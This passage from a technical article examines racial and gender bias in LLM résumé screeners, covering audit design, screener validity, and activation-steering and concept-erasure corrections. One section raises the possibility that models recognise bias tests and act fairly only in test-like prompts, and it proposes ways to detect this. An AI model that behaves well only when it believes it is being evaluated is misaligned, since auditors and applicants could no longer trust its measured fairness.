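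Another proposed explanation is that the anti-bias instructions themselves bias the model. The published results are evidence against the simplest version of this, because Mistral still favored Black applicants by 13 points under the fourth instruction, which explicitly rejects favoritism in either direction. But Karvonen and Marks report no results without an anti-bias instruction, so their data can't show how much such instructions contribute.

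One author found the imitation idea plausible but could not explain why a selectivity rule often raised the gap, in some cases from about 2 points to 10. The hiring bar may be part of the explanation, because a screener that accepts 95% of applicants makes few close decisions that a name could change. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B had the largest race gaps in the Meta context, and their acceptance rates also fell the most. The commercial models accepted 49% to 68% of applicants when answering directly, 80% to 87% when they gave reasons first, and 20% to 62% when the selectivity rule was added. Their gaps shrank when they accepted more applicants and grew when they accepted fewer. If so, the models may also lean toward Black applicants in the simple context without it showing in their answers.

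How strict a model is doesn't fully explain the size of its race gap. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted about 82% of applicants both in the simple context under the second instruction and in the Meta context under the third, but the race gap was 1.4 points in the simple context and 7.5 in the Meta context. Gemma-3 12B had a gap of 10.3 points with Meta's text and 5.3 with General Motors' text and the selectivity rule, although it accepted fairly similar shares of applicants. The content of the prompt therefore seems to affect the gap in ways other than by changing strictness. To separate the effects of content and strictness, researchers could record the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" in the open models, or make the simple context stricter without naming a company.

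If a correction makes the model more lenient, the gap will shrink even if the name influences the model as much as before. A fair comparison of steering and fine-tuning therefore has to report yes-rates along with gaps, preferably with both methods at the same yes-rate.

### How realistic the realistic prompts were

A real job posting mostly describes duties and requirements. In Karvonen and Marks's prompts, the job description section contained one sentence about mid-level IT roles, followed by text about the company's culture. A reader objected online that this hardly resembles a real job description. Karvonen called this a fair point and explained that the résumés came from people with very different skills and experience, so most would have been a poor match for any specific job. The paper lists the missing job descriptions among its limitations.

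The omission could widen or narrow the gap. If the prompt lists no requirements, the model has little to judge the résumé against, so the name may have more influence. But a demanding list of requirements would lower the yes-rate and could create more close calls. Karvonen and Marks note that the gaps were only 1 to 2 points in a large study by An and colleagues that included job descriptions. That study used another model and asked for scores, so it doesn't settle the question. Gao and colleagues also left out the text of the job ads, although they started from real ones.

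A recruiter can apply the selectivity rule by comparing applicants and picking the top 10%, but the model was given one résumé at a time and had to judge it without the others. GPT-4o accepted 20% of applicants under the rule, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 62%. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone until Karvonen and Marks doubled the number of interviews in the prompt. The rule should therefore be understood less as a simulation of selective hiring than as a way to make the model stricter.

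All the résumés also came from one occupation, IT. Models may associate race and gender with IT work differently than with nursing or warehouse work, and developers may have paid particular attention to technology jobs. "Realistic" in this study means that the prompt includes some of what real prompts contain. That was enough to show that a result from a bare prompt can't be trusted elsewhere, but an employer can't learn from it how large the gap would be in its own system.

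### Where the applicants come from

The four main sources of test applicants are filled-in templates, résumés collected from the internet, résumés written by a language model, and real applications.

Templates give the most control over test profiles. Gao and colleagues generated schools, employers and job titles by a fixed procedure, so they knew exactly what each profile contained and could produce thousands. But each profile is a short list of facts, without the prose, gaps and odd formatting of a real résumé.

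Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, made their templates more realistic by using career histories derived from anonymized real résumés and describing each job with sentences copied from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. This gave 1,073 résumés covering 232 job titles. Four models then summarized each résumé for real job postings, under names from eight combinations of race and gender. The factual sentences in the summaries hardly changed with the name. The closing sentence, which judged the applicant's fit, sometimes changed a lot, but without consistently favoring any group.

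Nghiem and colleagues admit that some of the careers are unrealistic but argue that this matters little, because every name is attached to the same careers. The comparison between names therefore remains valid, but the size of the effect could still differ for believable careers. They also call their results a likely lower bound on real-world bias, because real résumés contain more cues correlated with race and gender. Those cues could just as well reduce the bias, so the claim needs evidence.

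Scraped résumés have the variety that templates lack, but they differ in education and experience as well as race. A test can remove those differences in content by comparing versions of the same résumé under different names. Karvonen and Marks describe Veldanda and colleagues' study as changing the names on scraped résumés. If it did, Gao and colleagues' criticism that the résumés differ in more than race is not a serious objection to the study.

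A better objection is to the résumés themselves. Keita and colleagues took theirs from a public collection covering 24 occupational categories. The person who uploaded it described the résumés as examples from a commercial résumé-building site, so the study treats them as stand-ins for real applications. The IT résumés in the Karvonen and Marks study probably come from the same collection, though the paper doesn't name its source. The collection has been public since at least 2021, so models' pretraining data may include it. Old résumés also lack recent skills, which could lower the yes-rate for a "mid-level" job in 2025.

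Changing the name on a real résumé can produce an implausible person. The résumé may mention a women's college, a fraternity or a church that still points to the original applicant, so the edit introduces a contradiction as well as a new name. Gaebler and colleagues reduced this problem by assigning universities at random. Nearly all the employers' names in the collection Keita and colleagues used had already been replaced by a placeholder, which removes one set of clues but makes the résumés look less real. How much implausible combinations distort audit results is an open question.

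Researchers should at least check which group the model infers from each résumé. Keita and colleagues added names, affiliations and, for some groups, languages to their résumés, and asked four models to identify the group. The models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time but the White versions only 8% of the time. Most of the misses were answers that the group couldn't be determined. Comparing the Black and White versions in that study therefore means comparing résumés that signal race clearly with résumés that signal it weakly.

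**LLM-written résumés** are cheap to produce, fluent and easy to fit to a particular job. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a résumé for each. They told it to include small weaknesses, since a perfect applicant would leave no room for a higher score. They made 40 versions of each résumé by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. None of the versions named the applicant. Thirty-two volunteers, who weren't necessarily recruiters, rated 88.8% of the résumés they saw as realistic.

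The 18 models that Tan and colleagues tested could identify ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from these details. Résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian applicants generally did best, and those associated with Malay and Indian applicants worst. When models scored the résumés, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. Karvonen and Marks found the opposite gender gap, so the preference for women isn't a fixed property of recent models. The results also give another reason to doubt that written reasoning removes bias. Asking for a brief explanation before scoring slightly increased the average difference between groups, although the effect varied by model and was not statistically significant.

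The résumé details in the Singapore study may have signaled more than ethnicity and gender. Membership in a robotics club, for example, suggests technical interest, which an employer might reasonably value. To address this, Tan and colleagues also tested résumés that differed only in the applicant's stated languages, and all four models still chose the Chinese-associated version most often. No job in the study required a particular language, but Mandarin could be useful in many Singaporean workplaces.

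The baseline is also a problem, because each version in the head-to-head comparisons competed against a résumé with no section on languages and hobbies. Average win rates differed from 50% by about 10 points, while the best and worst groups were only 6 or 7 points apart. Having the extra section apparently mattered more than which group it suggested. In the other test, where models scored résumés from 1 to 100, Tan and colleagues counted how often each group tied for the top score. A group that scores one point lower no longer counts as tied, so this measure can make tiny differences look large.

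When a language model rewrites a résumé to suggest a different demographic group, it may also change how qualified the applicant seems. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, designed a procedure at the staffing company ManpowerGroup to prevent this. One stage writes a résumé with no sign of identity, and a later stage adds a single demographic signal under instructions to leave the qualifications unchanged. Inserting the signal with ordinary code, as Tan and colleagues did with their placeholders, is safer because nothing else in the text can change.

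Yashwant and colleagues also recommend using different model families to write and to score the résumés, in case a model prefers its own style. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) reported such a preference for AI-written résumés, and according to the industry website The State of AI, it was strongest in business fields such as sales and accounting. In a name audit, the two versions share the same text, so the preference largely cancels out when they are compared. It can still raise the yes-rate for all applicants, leaving fewer close calls. In a real applicant pool, where some people use a chatbot and others don't, it would affect who gets an interview.

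**Real applications** seem the best choice for external validity. *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching*, by Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, compared GPT-4's ratings with human ratings for 736 résumés submitted to real openings. In a Stanford student project called RecruitBench, Sood assembled 1,594 pairs of résumés and startup jobs and tested whether models could predict which applicants advanced to an interview. The best method reached an AUC of 0.685, which means it would score a randomly chosen applicant who advanced above a randomly chosen one who didn't 68.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Recruiters had already screened these applicants, which made the task harder.

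Real applications are private, so other researchers often can't inspect them or repeat the test. Researchers also have only past human decisions to check a model's choices against. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, compared general LLMs with a specialized hiring model on accuracy and bias. According to a later critique of such studies, past hires may reflect the recruiters' bias. No one learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job, either.

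Some researchers base their test profiles on real data instead. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, built synthetic profiles from real freelancers and projects on Malt, the European freelance marketplace where they work. They varied the attributes in every possible combination to estimate how much weight the model gives each one. They found little average discrimination against minority groups, but the model gave signs of productivity more or less weight depending on the applicant's group. A test that changes only the names on identical résumés could easily miss that difference. However, some of the combinations will be rare or implausible in real life.

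Templates or LLM-written résumés with inserted signals are best for showing whether the name caused a difference, while real résumés are best for checking that the result doesn't depend on tidy text. A test of steering or fine-tuning should use both, and a correction that works only on the synthetic applicants should be considered unproven.

### Whether the screener can judge qualifications

Most bias audits don't test whether the model screens applicants well. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this without relying on human decisions, by generating résumés so that they knew in advance which applicant was better. They collected 186 job descriptions, mostly for technology jobs, and had a language model list each job's required and preferred qualifications. For each job they generated a résumé that met exactly the requirements,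 a weaker version with one, two or three required qualifications removed, and a stronger version with the same number of preferred qualifications added.

The models saw two résumés and could choose one or abstain. Castleman and colleagues computed two scores, both of which concern construct validity:

- *Criterion validity* is the share of unequal pairs in which the model chose the better-qualified applicant.
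- *Discriminant validity* is the share of equal pairs, differing only in wording and demographic signals, in which the model abstained.

When the applicants differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in about 90% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini in about 55%. When they differed by three, Claude reached 99% and GPT-4o-mini about 92%. Most mistakes were failures to choose either applicant, but when Llama 3.1 8B made a mistake, it usually chose the weaker one.

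Castleman and colleagues took a small set of résumés that people had posted on Reddit, edited them to create the same known differences, and repeated the test. The table compares five of the nine models on software engineering jobs.

| Model | Chose the better applicant, synthetic | Chose the better applicant, Reddit | Abstained on equal pairs, synthetic | Abstained on equal pairs, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
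| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 92% | 95% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 87% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 81% | 37% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 66% | 18% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 43% | 96% | 98% |

Across all nine models, criterion validity fell by 9 points on average, so synthetic résumés evidently make the task easier, although the ranking of the models stayed roughly the same. Rewording the prompt also changed the results. Gemma 3 12B's score fell from 96% to 69% on the unequal pairs and rose from 37% to 89% on the equal ones, which suggests that the model had simply become more likely to abstain.

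When the models had to choose between equal applicants, they selected White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Explicit signals, such as an award from a professional association for a demographic group, had a larger effect than names. When only the name indicated the group, models wrongly preferred White men in 10% of equal pairs and the other groups in 11% or 12%. With explicit signals, the figures were 14% for White men and 22% to 25% for the others. However, the comparison using explicit signals has weaker internal validity, because an award can look like a real achievement and an association for White men would seem odd to most readers.

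A model can also rank applicants fairly well and still be erratic. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, created 102 applicants for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each applicant's résumé: the original, a wordier one, one in paragraphs instead of bullet points, one with AI-polished prose, and one with a scrambled layout like those produced by file conversion. An automatic check rejected versions that changed the facts. Six small open models scored every résumé separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores of applicants for the same job.

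Llama-3.1-8B did best, giving the stronger applicant the higher score in 78% of pairs, but its ranking of the pair changed 29.6% of the time when both résumés changed style. Mistral-7B ranked 64% of the pairs correctly and changed its ranking in 41.4%. Chen and Xiao call these changes reversals, which is a little strong because their formula also counts a change from a tie to a preference. In a fifth of the pairs, the applicants were at the same level of qualification, so a tie was the right answer. The models are also much smaller than the best ones available in 2026. Still, an audit that presents every applicant in a single style may measure a gap that would change in another style, so it makes sense to test several.

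A screener can treat all names alike and still fail to recognize qualifications. Llama 3.3 70B comes close to this on the Reddit résumés, where it abstained on 98% of the equal pairs and found the better applicant in only 43% of the others. Such a screener could be called fair in the way a lottery is, since no group does better than another, and some people would prefer a lottery to a biased recruiter. But applicants expect the résumés they prepare to count, and a screener that ignores them wrongs qualified applicants of any race. Nghiem and colleagues cite a related argument by the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that systematic arbitrary exclusion does harm even when it targets no group. The harm grows when many employers use the same model, because an applicant it rejects for no good reason may be rejected everywhere.

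Calling such a screener even-handed but invalid is clearer than using "fair" to cover both properties. Castleman and colleagues likewise treat validity and fairness as distinct and recommend measuring them together. The distinction also matters in American disparate-impact cases, because an employer can hardly show that a screener's criteria relate to the job if the screener can't identify the better applicant.

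Researchers can test a yes-or-no screener by removing a required qualification from applications and checking whether the yes-rate falls, both before and after steering or fine-tuning. If a correction closes the gap between names but the yes-rate no longer falls when the qualification is missing, the correction has damaged the screener.

### Whether models recognize the test

Models might behave differently if they recognize that they are being tested. A bare prompt with an obviously Black or White name and a warning about discrimination looks a lot like a published bias test, and a model trained to do well on such tests might treat applicants equally only in prompts like these. This could explain why the gaps were small in the simple context and large in the realistic one. But a stricter hiring bar or the company's description could also explain the difference, so it isn't evidence that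 the models recognized a test.

Karvonen and Marks mention only in passing that when models know they are being evaluated, it is hard to tell from behavior alone whether their reasoning is unbiased or a performance. In an exploratory analysis, they looked inside several models for features related to race and gender, which seemed more common in the models that later showed more bias. They had too few models to draw a conclusion and warned that they might have been picking out patterns that suited them. They searched the models' written reasoning only for mentions of race and gender, so they would have missed any remark about being tested.

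It is not yet known whether LLM screeners recognize hiring audits. Researchers could start by searching the models' reasoning for remarks about being tested. They could also ask models to estimate how likely each prompt is to be a test, then compare the bias gaps for prompts with high and low estimates. Until someone does this, the safest test prompt is one copied from a real screening system, with only the applicant's name changed.

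## How activation steering removes a demographic signal

Activation steering uses simple arithmetic, but two edits along the same direction can remove the same information and still disturb the rest of the model by different amounts. An edit that closes the gap between groups may also change how many applicants the model accepts.

### Three ways to edit an activation

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) put the main edits into a common notation in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, a study of how to control whether a chatbot refuses a request. Let **v** be an activation, **r** the difference between two groups' average activations, and **u** the vector **r** rescaled to length 1. The product **v**·**u**, found by multiplying the matching numbers in **v** and **u** and adding the results, measures how far the activation lies along the direction of **r**.

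- Adding a vector: **v**′ = **v** + α**r**, where the developer chooses the strength α
- Projecting the direction out: **v**′ = **v** − (**v**·**u**)**u**
- Affine concept editing: **v**′ = **v** − (**v**·**u**)**u** + b**u**, where b is a fixed target value

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the average activation is (2, 1) for White-named applicants and (0, 1) for Black-named ones. Then **r** = (2, 0) and **u** = (1, 0), so only the first number carries the signal. A particular White-named applicant might have the activation (1.8, 3).

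Adding **r** with α = −1 gives (−0.2, 3), whose first number is close to the Black average. But adding the same vector for every applicant shifts both groups together and leaves them 2 apart, so the developer has to add it for one group only. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Representation Surgery* that shifting one group by the difference in averages is the smallest one-group edit that makes the averages equal. In hiring, the developer would have to classify each applicant by race and then process the groups differently, which is awkward when the goal is to stop race from affecting the result.

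Projecting the direction out gives (0, 3). Affine editing with the midpoint as its target, b = (2 + 0) / 2 = 1, gives (1, 3). Neither edit requires knowing the applicant's group. Each sets the first number to a single value for every applicant, 0 for projection and 1 for affine editing, and leaves the second unchanged, so both remove the same information.

That value matters because later layers use it. In the example, projection shifts the average signal by 2 for White-named applicants and not at all for Black-named ones, so later layers receive the signal of a typical Black-named applicant for everyone. The affine edit shifts each group's average by only 1.

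The difference can be much larger, since zero has no special meaning in most models and typical activations may lie far from it. If the two averages were (12, 1) and (10, 1), projection would move applicants by about 11 to remove a difference of 2, and the next layer would receive an input unlike anything it processed in training. The affine edit would still move each group by 1. Marshall and colleagues saw one model produce strings of meaningless characters after projection and ordinary text after affine editing. Karvonen and Marks found that projection worked in early trials on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They suspect that the Gemma-3 models' unusually large activations caused this.

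Marshall and colleagues used the average activation for compliance as the reference point, because compliance is a natural baseline for refusal. Race and gender have no such baseline, so Karvonen and Marks used the midpoint between the two groups' averages.

### From invented decisions to a working correction

Karvonen and Marks took their directions from an existing set of prompts, few of which concern hiring. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write templates describing decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, issue a visa or go on a date with someone. Tamkin and colleagues kept 70 of the 96 templates after checking that a yes was always good for the person described. They filled each one with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave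 9,450 prompts that stated demographics outright. A second version signaled race and gender through names. One of the hiring prompts describes a 30-year-old accountant with glowing references and little experience, and asks whether a firm should make a job offer.

The correction has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompts for each group and average its activations at each layer, over all tokens. This gives an average for White and for Black people, and for men and for women.
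2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each number in the result by that number's standard deviation, and rescale the whole vector to length 1. The result is the demographic direction **u** for that layer.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along **u**, and take the midpoint as the target b.
4. While the model screens an applicant, reset every activation to the target along both directions.

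The last step uses the formula

**v**′ = **v** − (**v**·**u**_race − b_race)**u**_race − (**v**·**u**_gender − b_gender)**u**_gender

The division in step 2 gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot no matter who the prompt describes. Karvonen and Marks added it because it reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models' general abilities.

They edit every token at every layer because information about a name spreads to later tokens, so editing only the name could miss some of it. If they edited only one layer, later layers could reconstruct the applicant's race from other clues. The risk is that many small edits add up. Marshall and colleagues edited only one layer, near the middle of the model, and found that editing a poorly chosen layer either had no effect or made the output nonsensical.

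The switch from invented decisions to real résumés was a deliberate test of whether the edits would carry over to different prompts. Nguyen and Tan had earlier located race information with a more elaborate search method, distributed alignment search, but their edits carried over poorly from one prompt template to another.

### When race and gender overlap

The formula in step 4 computes the race and gender corrections separately from the original activation, then subtracts both from it. The result is exact only if the race and gender directions are perpendicular. Otherwise, each subtraction also changes the component that the other is meant to set.

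Let the race direction be **u**₁ = (1, 0), the gender direction **u**₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the activation **v** = (1, 1), and both targets zero. The activation's race component is 1 and its gender component is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Subtracting both gives

(1, 1) − 1 × (1, 0) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.84, −0.12)

The race component is now −0.84 and the gender component is −0.6 × 0.84 − 0.8 × 0.12 = −0.6. Both should be zero, but the edit overshot because it removed the shared part of the two directions twice, once for race and once for gender.

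The race component misses its target by the overlap, 0.6, times the size of the gender correction, 1.4. The error is therefore larger for applicants whose résumés signal gender more strongly, so the race component now carries some information about gender, with its sign reversed.

Making the corrections one after the other can bring back some of the signal removed first. Removing race first gives (0, 1), and then removing gender gives (−0.48, 0.36), which has no gender component but a race component of −0.48. The proper solution is to choose both corrections together, by solving two equations with two unknowns, so that both targets hold. In this example the result is (0, 0), but real activations have thousands of numbers, so meeting two targets leaves nearly everything else intact.

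Karvonen and Marks do not report how much their race and gender directions overlap. If the overlap were 0.05 instead of 0.6, the error in the race component would shrink from 0.84 to 0.07, which may be too small to change any decision. But the joint calculation takes almost no computing time, so there is little reason to leave it out.

### Equal along one direction, different elsewhere

Even with a single direction, resetting a component may leave the groups distinguishable. A linear classifier makes predictions by multiplying each number in an activation by a weight and adding up the results. *LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, shows that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at predicting an applicant's group exactly when the groups have the same average activation. The averages have to match in every direction, including those the developer never looked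 at.

Affine editing meets this condition when the direction is unscaled. The groups' averages differ only along **r**, so resetting the component along **r** makes them equal. Karvonen and Marks divide by standard deviations first, which usually changes the vector's direction.

Suppose the averages differ by (3, 8), and the standard deviations of the two numbers are 1 and 2. Dividing gives (3, 4), and rescaling to length 1 gives **u** = (0.6, 0.8). The difference between the averages has a component of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.2 along this direction. After the edit, what remains of the difference is

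(3, 8) − 8.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.92, 1.44)

The groups now match along **u**, but their averages are still 2.4 apart, down from about 8.5. A linear classifier could use the remaining difference to tell the groups apart.

LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, also rescales but then undoes the rescaling. Its formula is

**v**′ = **v** − W⁺PW(**v** − **m**)

Here **m** is the average of all activations. W is a *whitening* matrix, which rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions. P picks out the component that carries the group difference in the rescaled space, and W⁺ converts that component back to the original scale so that the formula can subtract it. In the example, dividing by the standard deviations can stand in for W. This turns the difference (3, 8) into (3, 4), which lies entirely along the chosen direction. Converting it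 back gives (3, 8), and subtracting that leaves zero. Of all edits of this general type that make the averages equal, the LEACE formula changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance.

*LEACE* also warns that when many layers are edited, each edit changes the input to the next layer, so directions computed from the unedited model may no longer be right. The remedy is to fit the layers in order, applying each edit before computing the next. Karvonen and Marks do not describe doing this.

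The evidence that LEACE is the better tool is mixed. In one test, a classifier predicted people's professions from the activations of BERT, an older language model, as it read their short biographies. Erasing gender cut the average gap between how often the classifier correctly identified men's and women's professions from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose again to 0.158. One possible reason is that men's and women's activations can have the same average overall but still differ within a profession, such as nursing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes between erasing a group difference globally and erasing it within each category of the task. In hiring, the important category is probably applicants with the same qualifications.

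In early trials on refusal, Marshall and colleagues found that LEACE did no better than affine editing and often did worse. Complete linear erasure doesn't guarantee fair decisions, because LLMs are not linear. Singh and colleagues point out that a more complex predictor may still recover the group when the averages are equal. Complete erasure also isn't strictly necessary, since a model can represent an applicant's race without using it. Karvonen and Marks say they aimed to neutralize the influence of race and gender on decisions without erasing every trace from the model, so their success depends on what happened to the decisions.

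### What happened to the gaps

Karvonen and Marks report that the edit usually reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. The table shows results for their four open models with Meta's careers page in the prompt, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. Each cell gives the figure before and after steering, except in the last column, which gives the change in points on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A negative gap is in favor of Black or female applicants.

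| Model | Race gap | Gender gap | Yes-rate, White | Yes-rate, Black | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −11.6 → +0.6 | −6.8 → −2.4 | 34% → 33% | 46% → 33% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | −2.1 → +0.5 | −0.3 → +0.5 | 79% → 80% | 81% → 79% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | −3.8 → −0.5 | −2.0 → −1.1 | 81% → 86% | 85% → 87% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −10.3 → −0.2 | −2.6 → −0.7 | 48% → 67% | 59% → 67% | −3.7 |

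This is a strong result for race. The edit nearly eliminated two gaps of more than 10 points, using directions from prompts that contained no résumés. With General Motors' culture text and the rule to accept only the top 10%, the race gaps fell from 2.5–5.7 points to 0.6 or less in all four models. The edit also reduced race gaps when only a college affiliation hinted at the applicant's race.

The gender results are weaker. Mistral kept about a third of its preference for women after steering. The 2.5-point limit also holds only for averages over the four instructions. Under the instruction to check for hidden assumptions, Gemma-3 12B favored women by 5.4 points after steering, up from 3.6 before. Each comparison uses 222 pairs, so the gap grew from a net 8 decisions to a net 12, which chance could easily explain. The results for each instruction still matter, because an employer would use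 only one, and gaps in opposite directions partly cancel in the average.

The published tables give gaps and yes-rates but not the number of discordant pairs, those in which changing the name changed the decision, so a gap near zero doesn't show that the name no longer affects the model's decisions. Karvonen and Marks must have counted these pairs to run McNemar's test, and publishing the counts would show whether it still does.

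The MMLU losses ranged from 0.1 to 3.7 points. The largest, from 73.2% to 69.5%, matters if an employer also uses the model for other work. Its effect on screening is hard to interpret because MMLU tests subjects such as law and chemistry, and a model could become worse at judging résumés, or stay as good as before, whether or not its score fell. Karvonen and Marks did not test whether the steered models still preferred better-qualified applicants.

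### Why one model became more lenient

In the simple context, steering changed the overall yes-rate by at most 1.8 points, but in the realistic context it raised Gemma-3 12B's rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the realistic context mainly to the correction of bias, which can be checked against the figures for each group.

Before steering, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48.3% of White-named applicants and 58.6% of Black-named ones. Steering raised the overall acceptance rate by 13.5 points. Raising everyone to the 58.6% rate would have added only about 5 points, and closing the gender gap in the same way would have added little more. If the racial and gender preferences add up, Black women, the most favored group, had an acceptance rate of about 60% before steering, 7 points below the overall rate afterward.

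The rate for Black-named applicants also rose, by 8.5 points, although the bias had been in their favor. Removing that advantage can't explain the increase, so steering evidently changed something besides the influence of race and gender. The pattern was the same with the General Motors text and the selectivity rule. The model's overall yes-rate rose from 59% to 74%, even though it was instructed to accept roughly one applicant in ten.

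Mistral's results do fit Karvonen and Marks's explanation. Its yes-rate for White-named applicants barely moved, while the rate for Black-named applicants fell by 13 points to about the same level, as one would expect if steering had only removed a bonus for Black applicants. Setting the activations to the midpoint between two groups doesn't put the yes-rate at the midpoint. Mistral ended near the lower of its two original rates, Gemma-2 27B between them, and Gemma-3 12B well above both.

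Steering reduced the influence of the applicant's name in Gemma-3 12B, and it also made the model more lenient. Greater leniency can shrink a gap on its own, but it can't account for the improvement here. Under the stronger legal warning, the unsteered model accepted 66% of applicants, about the same share as the steered model, and its race gap was still 9.9 points.

The target value is one possible cause. Karvonen and Marks computed b from one-paragraph decisions, and the activations for a long résumé with a company's culture text may lie elsewhere along the same direction. Suppose the group averages in the earlier two-number example, where the target was 1, were (6, 1) and (4, 1). Resetting everyone's first number to 1 would still make the groups equal, but it would also move every applicant by about 4, which could easily push a model toward yes. However, the same model's yes-rate hardly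 changed in the simple context (from 85.6% to 84.9%), so the cause would have to depend on the longer prompt.

Developers could test this by recomputing the midpoint from résumé prompts and checking whether the extra leniency disappears. They could also steer along a random direction, because editing a sensitive model at every token and layer may change its yes-rate regardless of what the direction represents. *LEACE* includes a similar control. Erasing part-of-speech information from a Llama model raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing an equally large random part of the activations left it at 0.69. Karvonen and Marks report no comparable control.

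### Editing only when a classifier detects bias

Applying steering less often could reduce the risk of disturbing decisions that were already fine. In *FairSteer*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) proposed checking whether the model is about to give a biased answer and editing the activation only if it is.

Li and colleagues built the method from BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people from different social groups. In one question, a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old have a meeting scheduled, and the model must say who forgot it. The text doesn't reveal who did, so "not enough information" is correct and "the 58-year-old" is the stereotyped answer. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the last token's activation, at a layer near the middle of the model, to predict whether the answer would be biased. To get a steering vector, they paired each of 110 questions with a biased and an unbiased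 answer and averaged the differences in activations. When the classifier puts the probability of an unbiased answer below 50%, the program adds the vector to the last token's activation.

The vector has to point from biased answers toward unbiased ones. The paper's formula subtracts in the wrong order, which would make the model more biased. *BiasGym* (Islam, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025), which tested the method on newer models, gives the correct order.

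The table shows BBQ results for three of the six models that Li and colleagues tested. The prompts for these results contained no example questions. The bias score covers questions whose text doesn't reveal the answer, and a score of zero means the model leans neither toward stereotypes nor against them.

| Model | Accuracy, no edit | Accuracy, always edited | Accuracy, edited on detection | Bias score, no edit | Bias score, always edited | Bias score, edited on detection |
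|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71% | 62% | 90% | 13.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% | 53% | 74% | 5.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 60% | 73% | 10.3 | 2.3 | 3.8 |

Adding the vector every time removed most of the bias but made two of these models less accurate than they were unedited, probably because it pushed them toward choosing "not enough information" even when the text gave the answer. With the classifier, accuracy rose in all three. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.4 points in each of the six models.

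The BBQ figures probably overstate the improvement, however, because most of the test questions had probably been used to train the classifier. Its training data included 58,492 BBQ questions, the same number as in the test. On UNQOVER, a separate set of similar questions, Llama 3's accuracy still rose from 21% to 58%. CrowS-Pairs is less similar, since it measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to a matched alternative. That rate fell by only 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points, from starting values of 68% to 71%, where 50% would mean no preference.

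Islam and colleagues had models write text about people from various countries and had another LLM score the text from 0 (no stereotype) to 3. On the stereotypes they had targeted, FairSteer reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average score only from 1.49 to 1.30, while a plain instruction in the prompt reduced it to 0.95. On 66 sentences about stereotypes they had not targeted, FairSteer reduced the average from 0.45 to 0.03, while the instruction reduced it to 0.17. They attribute FairSteer's weak result on the targeted stereotypes to its classifier, which they think needs more training examples. Their comparison isn't neutral, because their own method competes with FairSteer, but it suggests that conditional steering depends heavily on how well the classifier recognizes bias in a new task.

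None of these tests involved hiring, where biased decisions are harder to label. Researchers can label a BBQ answer as biased when it is wrong in a way that matches a stereotype, but a single hiring decision doesn't show whether the applicant's demographic group affected it. To train a classifier for screening, a developer would have to run each application under several names and label the ones where the decision changed. The classifier would then have to recognize those applications from only one version, and it might learn to detect borderline applications instead of bias.

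### Finding a direction without labeled pairs

Both methods so far need examples that someone has already sorted by group or by whether an answer is biased. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, instead sorted examples using the model's own predictions. They asked the model what gender each sentence indicated. For each sentence, they computed a disparity score, the probability of female words such as "she" and "woman" minus the probability of male ones. Sentences scoring above 0.05 formed the female set, those below −0.05 the male set, and the rest a neutral set.

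They then subtracted the neutral set's average from each activation and weighted the difference by its disparity score, so a sentence with a score of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a score of 0.1. To get the concept vector, they rescaled the female and male results to length 1 each and subtracted the male from the female. They chose the layer where an activation's position along this vector best predicted whether the model leaned female or male, which avoids testing the edit at every layer.

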